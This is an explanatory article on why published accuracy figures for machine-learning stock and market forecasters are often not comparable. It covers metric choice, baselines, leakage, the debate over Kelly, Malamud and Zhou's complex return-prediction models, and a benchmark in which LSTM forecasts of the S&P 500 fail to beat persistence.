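# Why reported accuracies of machine-learning price predictors are often not comparable

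## What a price predictor forecasts and how its accuracy is scored

Machine-learning price prediction uses models that learn patterns from past data to forecast the prices of shares, currencies, commodities and other assets. The inputs may be past prices and trading volumes, company accounts, news articles or social-media posts, and the models range from simple regressions to neural networks with many layers ("deep learning"). *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management* (Reis, Serra and Gama, 2025) reviewed 612 articles from 2018 to 2023 and found that price forecasting was the most common topic. Researchers usually sum up a model's performance in one or two scores, which readers often see without the details behind them.

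Papers score price predictors with different measures. *A Survey of Forex and Stock Price Prediction Using Deep Learning* (Hu, Zhao and Khushi, 2021) gathers the results of 88 papers. It lists an accuracy of 55.44 per cent and an F1 score of 0.7133 for a model that combined news headlines with price indicators, a correlation of 0.9564 for a model for Taiwanese financial shares, and a Sharpe ratio of 4.49 for a network that forecasts movements of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares. A frequently repeated figure from outside the survey is 87.6 per cent, for predicting the Dow Jones index from the mood of Twitter posts.

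The scores 0.9564, 0.7133 and 4.49 cannot be ranked against one another because they are different measures, and no general formula converts one into another. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. F1 combines precision, the share of predictions of one outcome that were correct, with recall, the share of actual cases of that outcome that were predicted. A correlation measures how closely two series move together. A Sharpe ratio divides average profit by its variability and has no upper limit.

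### What a model can forecast

The simplest target is the price level, such as a closing price of 203 dollars tomorrow. Another target is the return, which is the percentage change in the price. If P(t) is the price on day t, the one-day return is (P(t) − P(t−1)) ÷ P(t−1), so a move from 200 to 203 dollars is a return of 1.5 per cent. Many models forecast only the direction, which is whether the price will go up or down.

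Other predictors sort each period into three classes (up, stable, down), so the researcher must decide how large a change counts as a move. If a share's daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a threshold of 0.1 per cent puts 8 per cent of days in the stable class, and a threshold of 0.5 per cent puts 38 per cent there. With a threshold of 2 per cent, a model that always predicts "stable" would be right on 95 per cent of days.

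A researcher can also simulate trading on past data with a rule based on the forecasts, such as "buy when the model predicts a rise", and report the profit. This simulation is called a backtest.

Tomorrow's share price is easy to forecast closely because it is usually near today's. If a share closed at 100 dollars today, it will very probably close between 98 and 102 dollars tomorrow, and a forecast of 100 will miss by about 0.8 per cent on an average day. The return, which is the percentage change from today's price to tomorrow's, is very hard to forecast at all. Reis and colleagues give the standard reason to expect returns to look random, which is Eugene Fama's efficient market hypothesis. If prices already reflect the available information, past prices offer no reliable guide to the next change.

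Noise can dominate returns even in markets that are not perfectly efficient. A forecast that has a correlation of 0.05 with the next day's return accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the variation in returns (the square of 0.05). If both series follow bell curves centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right 51.6 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, an accuracy of 55 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.16, and an accuracy of 88 per cent requires 0.93, which would leave only 14 per cent of the daily variation unexplained. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026), a comparison of models on daily futures prices from 2010 to 2025, identifies the signal-to-noise ratio as one of the main determinants of a model's performance and warns against carrying results over from other fields.

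### The metrics

The formulas below, except the one for R-squared, follow *Stock Market Prediction via Deep Learning Techniques* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The examples for accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all use the same imaginary 100-day test, in which the price rose on 48 days. The model predicted a rise on 60 days and was right on 36 of them. It predicted a fall on the other 40 days and was right on 28 of them.

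| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (root mean squared error) | √(average of (forecast − actual)²) | Misses of 1, 1 and 2 dollars: √(6 ÷ 3) = 1.41 dollars |
| MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) | average of (size of miss ÷ actual price) × 100 | Forecasts of 99 and 204 for prices of 100 and 200: (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5 per cent |
| Directional accuracy | correct calls ÷ all calls | (36 + 28) ÷ 100 = 64 per cent |
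| Precision | correct "up" calls ÷ all "up" calls | 36 ÷ 60 = 0.60 |
| Recall | correct "up" calls ÷ all actual rises | 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67 |
| R-squared | 1 − (model's summed squared errors ÷ reference forecast's summed squared errors) | 1 − 98 ÷ 100 = 0.02 |
| Sharpe ratio | (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of return | 0.05 per cent ÷ 1 per cent = 0.05 a day, or 0.05 × √252 = 0.79 a year |

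The risk-free rate is the return on a safe asset such as a short-term government bill, and 252 is the usual number of trading days in a year. Lower values are better for RMSE and MAPE, and higher values are better for the other measures. Zou and colleagues reverse this in places, evidently by mistake.

RMSE is in the units of the price, so an error of 10 is trivial for an index at 25,000 but huge for most exchange rates. MAPE removes the units but makes any forecast of the price level look accurate. The answer of "100" above has a MAPE of about 0.8 per cent, and subtracting that from 100 gives an "accuracy" of 99.2 per cent. The highest accuracy that Hu, Zhao and Khushi record, 98.49 per cent for a model of the Spanish company Acciona, was probably calculated in a similar way. Their tables also give that model an RMSE of 0.0151, and 1 − 0.0151 is 0.9849. If so, this "accuracy" doesn't measure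 how often the model got the direction right.

Directional accuracy should be reported with its base rate, the share of cases in the most common class, which is the accuracy of always guessing that class. The headline model has an accuracy of 55.44 per cent and an F1 score of 0.7133. If both figures come from one test and the F1 score is for rises, together they imply that correct "up" calls make up 55.44 per cent of all days and correct "down" calls make up none, give or take rounding. A model that answered "up" every day, in a period when prices rose on 55.44 per cent of days, would have a precision of 0.5544, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 1.1088 ÷ 1.5544, which is 0.7133.

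Ding (2026) found a smaller gap between metrics in S&P 500 data from 2013 to 2024. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, was more accurate than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but both had an AUC close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen rising day higher than a randomly chosen falling day.

With three classes, each class has its own F1 score, and the researcher has to average them. Suppose "stable" covers 80 per cent of cases and has an F1 score of 0.9, while "up" and "down" cover 10 per cent each and score 0.3. The plain average, called macro F1, is 0.5, while the average weighted by class size is 0.78. The choice of average matters especially in studies of order books (the lists of standing offers to buy and sell), where F1 is often a headline score.

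R-squared depends on the reference forecast. For price levels the customary reference is the average price over the test period, which is a very poor forecast for a share with a trend. If a share climbs steadily from 100 to 200 dollars and typically moves 2 dollars a day, the variance of its price is about 833 and the average squared error from repeating yesterday's price is about 4, which gives an R-squared of about 0.995. The same forecast has an R-squared of exactly 0 when yesterday's price is the reference. The correlation of 0.9564 for the Taiwanese shares is doubtful for the same reason, since two series with a common trend correlate highly regardless of their daily movements.

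A Sharpe ratio scores a trading rule as much as a forecast. It changes with position sizes, fees and the time unit. The 0.05 and the 0.79 in the table are the same result in different time units. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FinTSB*, a proposed common benchmark for financial forecasting, say that forecast errors show little correlation with investment returns and that many studies leave out transaction fees.

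### Training data, test data and leakage

Researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on training data, use validation data to choose between versions of it, and keep test data for a final measurement. A score is in-sample if it comes from data used to build, tune or choose the model, and out-of-sample otherwise. Validation scores are therefore in-sample, and so are test scores if the researcher adjusts the model after seeing them. In a walk-forward test, the researcher trains the model on past data, tests it on the period that follows, then moves both windows forward and repeats.

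The distinction matters because models can overfit, meaning they capture accidental features of their training data. A regression with 20 adjustable coefficients can reproduce 20 daily returns exactly, even if coin tosses generated them, but its forecast for day 21 will be useless.

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that nobody would have had when the forecast was made. It is usually called look-ahead bias when the information comes from after the forecast date. Routine processing can introduce it. If a researcher rescales ten years of prices by the highest price in the whole period, every early figure contains some information about how far the price will later climb. Hu, Li and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each stock only against other stocks on the same day. The model itself can also cause leakage. Zou and colleagues describe how ordinary convolution, which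 combines neighbouring points of a series, can mix data from time t + 1 into the calculation for time t. Causal convolution prevents this by combining only present and past points.

### Baselines

A baseline is a simple forecast that a model must beat before its score shows any skill. For the price level, Reis and colleagues argue that the main baseline should be the persistence forecast, which uses today's price as the forecast for tomorrow. For direction, the obvious baseline is always guessing the more common direction, and for a trading rule it is buying the asset and holding it. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a general guide for engineers and computer scientists, Krishnamachari (2026) asks researchers to compare their model with the strongest reasonable alternative and to choose a primary metric before running the experiment.

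*Applications of deep learning in stock market prediction* (Jiang, 2020) surveyed 124 papers and listed the baselines used for each model. Most baselines are rival models, often another neural network. Random guessing appears twice and buying and holding three times, but the persistence forecast, which uses yesterday's price as the prediction, never appears. A paper can therefore show a real improvement over another network even when both are less accurate than the persistence forecast.

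### Scores side by side

Jiang also sorted the papers by metric under 27 headings, from accuracy and RMSE to some that only one paper used. Two papers formally tested whether their model's advantage over the baselines was more than chance. Fourteen had published their data and eight had published their code, so a reader who wanted a fair comparison would have had to rebuild the experiment for most of the others.

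The survey by Zou and colleagues groups 21 typical papers under accuracy-based, error-based and return-based metrics, and lists the papers' data and years separately. No two of the 21 appear with the same metric, data and period. Three use the CSI 300, but their results cannot be ranked because one has a mean squared error for 2013 to 2017, another an accuracy for 2017, and the third a Sharpe ratio for 2005 to 2018.

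Studies that use the same market and metric can still cover different years. Among models for mainland Chinese shares, Hu, Li and colleagues found one with data from 2008 to 2022, another from 2010 to 2020 and two from 2008 to 2020. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic price series, also criticizes the use of different historical periods.

Hu, Zhao and Khushi ranked the papers they surveyed separately by each metric. Their RMSE ranking puts a model of the dollar-yen exchange rate, with an error of about 0.0004, among the best and a model of the Dow Jones index, with an error of 347, among the worst. This is misleading because most of the gap comes from the units of the two series. The Dow stood in the tens of thousands, and the Dow model's MAPE was 1.03 per cent, which the three researchers praise as great performance.

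The accuracy ranking has a similar fault. *A LSTM-based method for stock returns prediction*, a study of Chinese shares with 311,361 test sequences, ranks last at 27.2 per cent. Its abstract gives the accuracy of random prediction as 14.3 per cent, or one in seven, which suggests that the model had to choose among seven bands of return. It was nearly twice as accurate as chance, yet it ranks well below the model with 55.44 per cent, a score that always predicting "up" could have matched.

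## Forecasts of the stock market's return: good in-sample fit, poor out-of-sample fit

Economists have tried for more than a century to forecast the stock market's return. Modern studies mostly use the same monthly returns on a broad index of US shares since 1926 and the same set of about 15 predictors, such as the dividend yield and interest rates. They usually forecast the excess return, which is the market's return minus the return on short-term government bills. Even when studies share a market, a target and a metric, their R-squared values can have opposite signs because some are in-sample and others out-of-sample.

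### The score of ten useless predictors

Suppose a researcher uses least squares to fit 120 months of returns with an intercept and ten predictors that are pure noise. Once the average return is subtracted, the 120 returns can vary in 119 independent ways. Each useless predictor accounts for 1/119 of that variation on average, by chance, so the ten together account for an average of 10 ÷ 119, or 8.4 per cent. This share is the in-sample R-squared, and its expected value with P useless predictors and T observations is P ÷ (T − 1).

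The researcher then uses the regression to forecast new months. The usual baseline is the historical average, the mean of past returns. If monthly returns have variance σ², the average of 120 past months has an expected squared error of σ² × (1 + 1/120), where the 1/120 comes from error in estimating the true mean. The regression forecast also includes the new values of the ten predictors multiplied by their estimated coefficients. Because the true coefficients are all zero, these terms add only error.

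Each coefficient adds about σ² ÷ 120 to the squared error, so ten add about 8.3 per cent of σ². The exact figure is slightly higher because the ten predictors are correlated by chance within the 120 months. For normally distributed predictors, the regression's expected squared error is the historical average's multiplied by 1 + P ÷ (T − P − 2), here 1 + 10/108. R-squared against the historical average is one minus the ratio of the two errors, so the regression on these worthless predictors scores about −9.3 per cent out-of-sample, compared with 8.4 per cent in-sample.

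A negative out-of-sample R-squared does not prove that a predictor is useless. For example, a predictor that truly explains 0.5 per cent of the variance of returns has an expected out-of-sample R-squared of about −0.35 per cent when its coefficient is estimated from 120 months of data, because the error in the coefficient adds more to the forecast error than the signal removes. On average, it beats the historical average only with more than about 200 months, or 17 years, of training data.

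### Welch and Goyal's test, and Campbell and Thompson's reply

In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the standard predictors of the equity premium, which is the expected excess return on shares. Later researchers reused their data, which include the ratios of dividends, earnings and book value to share prices, inflation, interest rates, the yield gap between risky and safe bonds, the recent variance of share prices and the net issue of new shares.

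*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these predictors had little forecasting ability out-of-sample. It adds that the linear models in the 2008 study got worse after 1974, probably because many predictors worked only in the periods in which researchers had found them. If so, the original results were in-sample in two ways, because the same data were used to choose the predictors and to estimate their coefficients. Goyal and Welch repeated the exercise with Zafirov in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2024), which Guo and colleagues cite for the same conclusion.

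John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied to the 2008 study in the same issue of the *Review of Financial Studies* with *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample: Can Anything Beat the Historical Average?* They recommended replacing negative forecasts of the excess return with zero, because few investors would hold shares they expected to do worse than government bills. This also limits the errors caused by badly estimated coefficients. If a regression forecasts an excess return of −3 per cent for a month and the actual figure is 1 per cent, replacing the forecast with zero reduces the error from 4 percentage points to 1.

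Their measure of out-of-sample fit, which is now standard, is R-squared with the historical average as the reference forecast:

R²(out-of-sample) = 1 − Σ(r(t) − f(t))² ÷ Σ(r(t) − a(t))²

Here r(t) is the return in month t, f(t) is the model's forecast, and a(t) is the historical average calculated only from earlier months.

Campbell and Thompson also linked this number to the profit of an investor who weighs average return against variance and therefore invests in proportion to the expected excess return divided by its variance. Without a forecast, the investor's average profit is proportional to S², the square of the market's monthly Sharpe ratio. With a forecast that explains a share R² of the variance, it is proportional to (S² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²). Guo and colleagues put the market's annual Sharpe ratio for 1931 to 2020 at 0.51, so S² is 0.51² ÷ 12, or about 0.022. An R-squared of 0.5 per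 cent is almost a quarter of that, so it would raise the average profit by 24 per cent and the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.57.

This calculation assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients, so it does not show that a small in-sample R-squared is valuable. In a ten-year sample of monthly returns, one useless predictor has an expected in-sample R-squared of 1 ÷ 119, or 0.84 per cent, which is more than the 0.5 per cent that would be valuable if the coefficients were known.

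### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

A regression with more coefficients than observations usually has an in-sample R-squared of 100 per cent, even if its predictors are useless for forecasting. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that such models can still forecast the market better than small ones. The paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, set off a dispute that continues.

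Lazarus (2022), a conference discussion that shares its title with the paper *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, gives two possible explanations for the poor results since 2008. Either returns are unpredictable, or they are predictable through a relationship too complicated or changeable for simple regressions to capture. The paper starts from the second explanation.

The three researchers began with 14 of Welch and Goyal's variables and the previous month's market return. They multiplied these 15 predictors by random weights, added up the results and applied a wave function such as the sine to the sum, which gave one "random Fourier feature". They repeated this with new random weights to make up to 12,000 features. The features contain no new information, but a weighted sum of thousands of them can approximate almost any curved relationship between the predictors and the return.

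They then fitted the features to the returns of the latest 12 months. Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients reproduce 12 returns exactly, and the "ridgeless" method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. Ridge regression, a variant, penalizes large coefficients, which pulls the forecasts towards zero. The researchers used the forecast for the next month to set the size of the position in the market, and repeated the procedure every month in a walk-forward test.

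Their theory predicts that forecasts become very unstable when the number of features is close to the number of observations, because only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly and it may be extreme. As the number of features grows further, more sets of coefficients fit exactly, so the smallest of them gets smaller and the forecasts become more stable. Statisticians call the fall, spike and second fall in forecast error "double descent". The researchers proved that, under their assumptions and with the best penalty, R-squared and the Sharpe ratio both keep rising with the size of the model.

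In data from 1926 to 2020, Kelly and colleagues reported that market timing raised the Sharpe ratio by up to about 0.47 a year over buying and holding, with t-statistics near 3. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant. *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides by Kelly (2025), gives the large model a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a t-statistic of 2.9 for its alpha, the average return left after accounting for the strategy's market exposure. The vast majority of the models had a substantially negative out-of-sample R-squared.

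A model can have a negative R-squared and a positive Sharpe ratio because forecasts of the wrong size lower only the R-squared. If 1 per cent of the variance of returns is predictable, and a model's forecasts have exactly the right pattern but are five times too large, the errors have a variance of 0.99 + 16 × 0.01 = 1.15 times that of returns, and the R-squared is −15 per cent. A trader who follows these forecasts holds positions five times too large, which multiplies both the average profit and its standard deviation by five, so the Sharpe ratio is the same as with perfect forecasts.

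The choice of metric alone cannot settle whether the large model works. A good Sharpe ratio shows that the positions were profitable, but the critics asked where the profit came from.

### Where the profit came from

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that when a model has far more features than training months, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. The weight on each past return depends on how closely the predictors at that time resemble today's. The dividend yield and most of the other predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one, and recent returns get the largest weights. The result is a momentum strategy, which buys after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different from today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes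 smaller positions.

Nagel built a simple rule with the same two properties. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model. After he controlled for exposure to both the market and this rule, the 12,000-feature model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.9.

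That leaves open whether the large model had learned momentum from the data. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial component to past returns, so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from its training data should have reversed its positions or at least stopped trading on momentum. The large model kept buying after rises and lost money relative to the market, with a t-statistic of −1.8. In a second test, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the predictors, which destroys most of their information about returns but keeps their slow movement and their changes in volatility. The information ratio (alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the market does not explain) fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

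He also calculated how well a model trained on 12 months of data could perform in the best case. In a simulated market with the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assume, a regression on the correct 12,000 predictors would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.017. Even without noise in returns, it would earn only about 0.10, because 12 observations determine the coefficients in only 12 of 12,000 directions. The published information ratios are close to 0.3.

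Guo and colleagues gave a still simpler explanation in August 2026. Kelly and colleagues had left the intercept out of their regression. Most of the features hardly move over 12 months, so the regression can use them in place of an intercept and reproduce the past year's average return. When Guo and colleagues put the intercept back, the ridgeless model's profits had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a strategy that sets its position by the 12-month average. The model's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.18 relative to the market, but only 1.46 after they also controlled for the 12-month average.

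They then left the intercept out again and subtracted each feature's average over the training window, so that the features could no longer act as a constant. Most of the performance disappeared. The table gives their annual Sharpe ratios for the ridgeless model with 12,000 features and for two simple alternatives.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
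| Position set by the 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Large model with an intercept | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Large model without an intercept, as in the original | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Large model without an intercept, feature averages removed | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Over the full period, every timing strategy has a lower Sharpe ratio than buying and holding. This doesn't contradict the original claim, because a strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio can still improve a portfolio that already holds the market, and alpha measures that improvement. But the result depends heavily on the early decades. None of the timing strategies in the table has a significant alpha after 1975, and Nagel found that almost all of the gains came before the 1970s.

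The 12-month average does not fully explain the results of the original specification, which has no intercept. The correlation with the average-based strategy is only 0.38, and the remaining alpha has a t-statistic of 1.88, just short of the usual significance threshold. The version with an intercept has a t-statistic of 1.46, which is stronger evidence against the large model.

### The replies

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. In their own placebo test, the strategy's profits disappeared when artificial predictors replaced the real ones, which suggests that the real predictors mattered. Nagel objects that their artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing to which he attributes the profits. When he used artificial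 predictors that preserved this timing, the profits remained.

According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also argued that Nagel's rule is an unfair benchmark because he derived it from the large model after seeing the results. The complaint is reasonable because nobody can show that an investor in 1935 would have chosen that rule. It does not apply to the 12-month average, which requires no knowledge of the large model.

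Kelly and Malamud defended leaving out the intercept by arguing that the mean monthly return is only 0.007, close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns have a mean of 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean lecture slides, summarises another defence, that leaving out the intercept was meant to stop the model from picking up the momentum effect.

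A paper of December 2025 takes another line. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that a poor out-of-sample R-squared says little about how predictable returns really are, because it includes the cost of estimating the model. They calculate a lower bound for this cost, L, from the predictors alone, and add it back:

true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) ÷ (1 + L)

For the ten useless predictors, L is about 0.09 and the out-of-sample R-squared is about −0.09, so the bound is correctly zero. If the out-of-sample R-squared had been −0.02, the bound would be 0.07 ÷ 1.09, or about 6 per cent. For the US market return, Chen and colleagues find a negative out-of-sample R-squared but a true predictability of at least 20 per cent.

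By the Campbell–Thompson formula, an investor who knew that relationship could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, more than three times the market's. No model has come near this, and the bound gives no method for finding one. It also rests on the assumption that the unpredictable part of returns is independent from month to month and always equally volatile, but real markets have calm and turbulent periods. The 20 per cent is an estimate of what a forecaster who knew the relationship could achieve, so it is not comparable with the score of any actual forecast.

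### Benchmark, training window and random draws

Some of the disagreement comes from choices that are not visible in a headline figure, such as how the benchmark average is calculated. Guo and colleagues calculate it over the same rolling window as the model's training data, so a model trained on 12 months is compared with a 12-month average. An expanding window would use every return since the start of the data. If returns are independent with a constant mean, a 12-month average has an expected squared error of 1.083σ² and a 50-year average 1.002σ². A constant forecast equal to the 50-year average would then score an R-squared of 7.5 per cent against the 12-month average with no skill at timing the market. Guo and colleagues report about −1 per cent for the ridgeless model, which under the same assumptions would be about −9 per cent against the 50-year average.

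Chen and colleagues measure R-squared against a forecast of zero, which is easier to beat than a forecast of the average return because the market rises on average. If returns have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of about 1, as volatility-scaled returns do, a constant forecast of 0.16 scores 2.5 per cent. They cite out-of-sample values of 1 to 2 per cent for the best machine-learning models of monthly returns. If those values use the same reference, they do not show that the models beat a constant forecast.

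Kelly and colleagues also divide each return by the volatility of the preceding 12 months. Nagel shows that this scaling can create some predictability by itself, because a constant average return divided by a changing volatility is not constant. He put the effect at an R-squared of about 0.43 per cent. When he used unscaled returns, the large model's information ratio fell from 0.296 to 0.255 and its t-statistic from 2.8 to 2.4.

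The market-timing strategy did better with a 12-month training window than with longer ones, although more data should help a model that learns. Nagel takes this as a further sign that the strategy was following momentum. Guo and colleagues found a significant alpha for a 120-month window, even after allowing for the historical average, but only with a small penalty. An investor would have had to know in advance which penalty to use. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month from past data alone, the t-statistic was 1.90, and artificial data with no predictive content produced a higher value in about a quarter of trials.

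The original paper's best penalty has a similar problem. The researchers reported results for a wide range of penalties, which is good practice, but anyone who quotes only the highest Sharpe ratio has used the test results to choose it. By the definition used here, that ratio is in-sample, even though each forecast used only earlier data.

Each set of random weights gives a slightly different model, which adds another source of variation. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which repeats the method with 600 features, averages over several hundred draws of the weights to cancel this noise. The order of averaging matters. Kelly and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 draws and averaged the ratios. Daniel Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts first, then calculated one Sharpe ratio, and found that large models lost their advantage over small ones.

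Suppose each draw gives a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, and the strategies are equally volatile. If their returns have a correlation of 0.25, as might happen with few features, the average of the Sharpe ratios is 0.2 but the Sharpe ratio of the combined strategy is 0.4, because the noise partly cancels. If the correlation is 0.99, as with 12,000 features, both figures are about 0.2. Buncic's method therefore raises the Sharpe ratio of small models and leaves that of large ones almost unchanged. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is really one large model, so the comparison does not count against size. Both calculations are correct, but one measures the average performance of single draws and the other measures the performance of the combined strategy, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

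### What remains in dispute

Both sides report that, measured by squared error, the large models forecast the market's return no better than the historical average. The critics do not claim that large models are always worse. Nagel expects a large model with suitable shrinkage to beat a small one that leaves out relevant predictors, given enough data. Guo and colleagues point out that combinations of forecasts have beaten the historical average in earlier work.

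Researchers disagree about whether the Sharpe ratio of the 12-month strategy reflects anything learned from the 15 predictors. The evidence favours the critics, mainly because the profits survived when Nagel scrambled the predictors and shrank when Guo and colleagues removed the features' averages. It is less clear how far the criticism applies to studies of individual stocks, which have much richer training data because each month supplies a return for every company. There, a related model by Kelly, Malamud and others did substantially better with 360 months of training data than with 12, which Nagel regards as a sign of real learning.

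For portfolios that choose among many individual stocks, the argument is about which large model to use. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, first released April 2026) compares two methods, using up to 432 million candidate factors and 180 months of training data. One method spreads its weight over all the factors, while the other selects at most 180 of them. The first did better with fewer candidates, but at the largest size the selective method had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. These ratios are about nine times the 0.4 for market timing, but because they come from choosing among stocks, they are not evidence that anyone can forecast the market's return nine times better.

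## Neural networks that predict the closing level of a stock index

Forecasts of the market's monthly return rarely reach an out-of-sample R-squared of 2 per cent, but papers on forecasting tomorrow's closing level often report more than 99 per cent. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) examined how much skill such scores reflect by training hundreds of models to forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. On average, none of the model designs beat the persistence forecast, which repeats today's close.

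Their design follows the influential article *Predicting stock market index using LSTM* (Bhandari, Rimal and colleagues, 2022), which reported that a single-layer LSTM forecast the S&P 500 better than deeper networks did.

### How the test worked

The data run from January 2006 to July 2025. Each model received nine inputs for each day: the closing level, the VIX (an index of expected volatility), the strength of the dollar, the main US interest rate, the unemployment rate, a survey of consumer sentiment, and three indicators calculated from past prices. These measure momentum, the size of daily price swings, and recent gains relative to recent losses.

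Sitaula and Opitz split the data by date. They used the first 80 per cent, about 3,840 trading days up to September 2021, for training, with the last tenth of that as validation data. They tested on the remaining 966 days. They rescaled the inputs with averages and standard deviations from the training data only.

The simplest models were five linear regressions. One used ordinary least squares, and the other four (ridge, Lasso, elastic net and Bayesian ridge) limit the size of the coefficients in different ways. The others were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read the latest five days in order and carry a summary forward from one day to the next. Some were plain RNNs, and some were LSTMs, which have gates that control what the network keeps in its memory.

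The two researchers tried 24 network layouts, with one to three layers and 10 to 200 units in the first. For each layout, they used the validation data to choose the training settings, then trained the network 30 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 720 networks. The table gives the average test scores of the layouts they selected to represent each type, and of the best linear model.

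| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | MAPE (per cent) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.817 | 0.9973 |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | 0.864 | 0.9971 |
| LSTM, one layer (30 units) | 54.06 | 0.843 | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, two layers (150 and 100 units) | 54.41 | 0.847 | 0.9971 |
| RNN, one layer (50 units) | 56.27 | 0.881 | 0.9970 |
| RNN, three layers (100, 50 and 20 units) | 53.97 | 0.837 | 0.9972 |

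Persistence does better on all three metrics. As in the 2022 article, the best single-layer LSTM beat the best deeper one. The margin was only 0.35 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (0.56 points for the single-layer network). Plain RNNs did better with more layers. The paper gives a second figure for the three-layer RNN, 54.62, which contradicts its table, but persistence has the lower error with either figure.

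Two features of the design favour the models. The researchers chose the representative layouts by their scores on the test data, so those scores are partly in-sample. They also filled in monthly statistics "within their reporting period". If this means June's unemployment rate appears in the data from the start of June, the models received it weeks before it was published.

The models may also have been less accurate because they were never refitted after September 2021, while the index rose from about 4,500 points to more than 6,000, above anything in the training data. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) show in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that models trained on raw levels can fail badly outside the range of their training data. Sitaula and Opitz suggest a walk-forward test as a next step, and regular refitting might improve the networks' scores.

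They also tested whether the difference from persistence could be due to chance. They trained ten copies of the best single-layer LSTM and ten of the three-layer RNN, and averaged each group's forecasts. The averages had RMSEs of 53.90 and 53.71 respectively. A Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasts' squared errors day by day, gave p-values of 0.178 and 0.250. If the forecasts were equally accurate, differences at least this large would arise about 18 and 25 per cent of the time.

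The test cannot show that persistence is better than the networks, but it limits how much better the networks could be. The LSTM group's average squared error was 79.5 higher than persistence's, with a standard error of about 59. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −36 to 195, which corresponds to an RMSE between 52.8 and 55.0 for the LSTM group. The lower RMSE would be a 0.6 per cent improvement on persistence.

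### Smoothed test prices

Sitaula and Opitz name three practices that make published scores look better. The first is wavelet denoising of the test prices, which splits the series into slow and fast components, shrinks the fast ones and adds everything up again to give a smoother line. They cite a 2017 paper by Bao, Yue and Rao as an example. Sitaula and Opitz accept smoothing the prices that a model learns to predict, as long as the test uses real prices. If the test prices are smoothed too, the RMSE measures the model's error against prices at which nobody could have traded.

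A three-day average is cruder than a wavelet filter, but it shows the effect of smoothing. Each day's smoothed price is the average of the closes on the day before, that day and the day after. This example assumes that daily moves are independent and typically as large as those in the test, so persistence has an RMSE of 53.2 points on real prices.

| Forecast for tomorrow | Scored against | RMSE |
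|---|---|---|
| Today's real close | Tomorrow's real close | 53.2 |
| Today's real close | Tomorrow's smoothed price | 39.6 |
| Today's smoothed price | Tomorrow's smoothed price | 30.7 |

The first two rows use the same forecast, but the error is a quarter lower in the second because averaging removes part of the move that the forecast misses. The third row also has leakage, because today's smoothed price already includes tomorrow's close. If yesterday's close was 100, today's is 102 and today's smoothed price is also 102, then tomorrow's close must be 3 × 102 − 100 − 102 = 104.

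Smoothing also makes the direction of the series predictable. Each move of the smoothed line combines three daily moves, two of which it shares with the previous move, so successive moves have a correlation of two-thirds. A rule that always predicts another move in the same direction would be right 73 per cent of the time, even though the real price moves at random.

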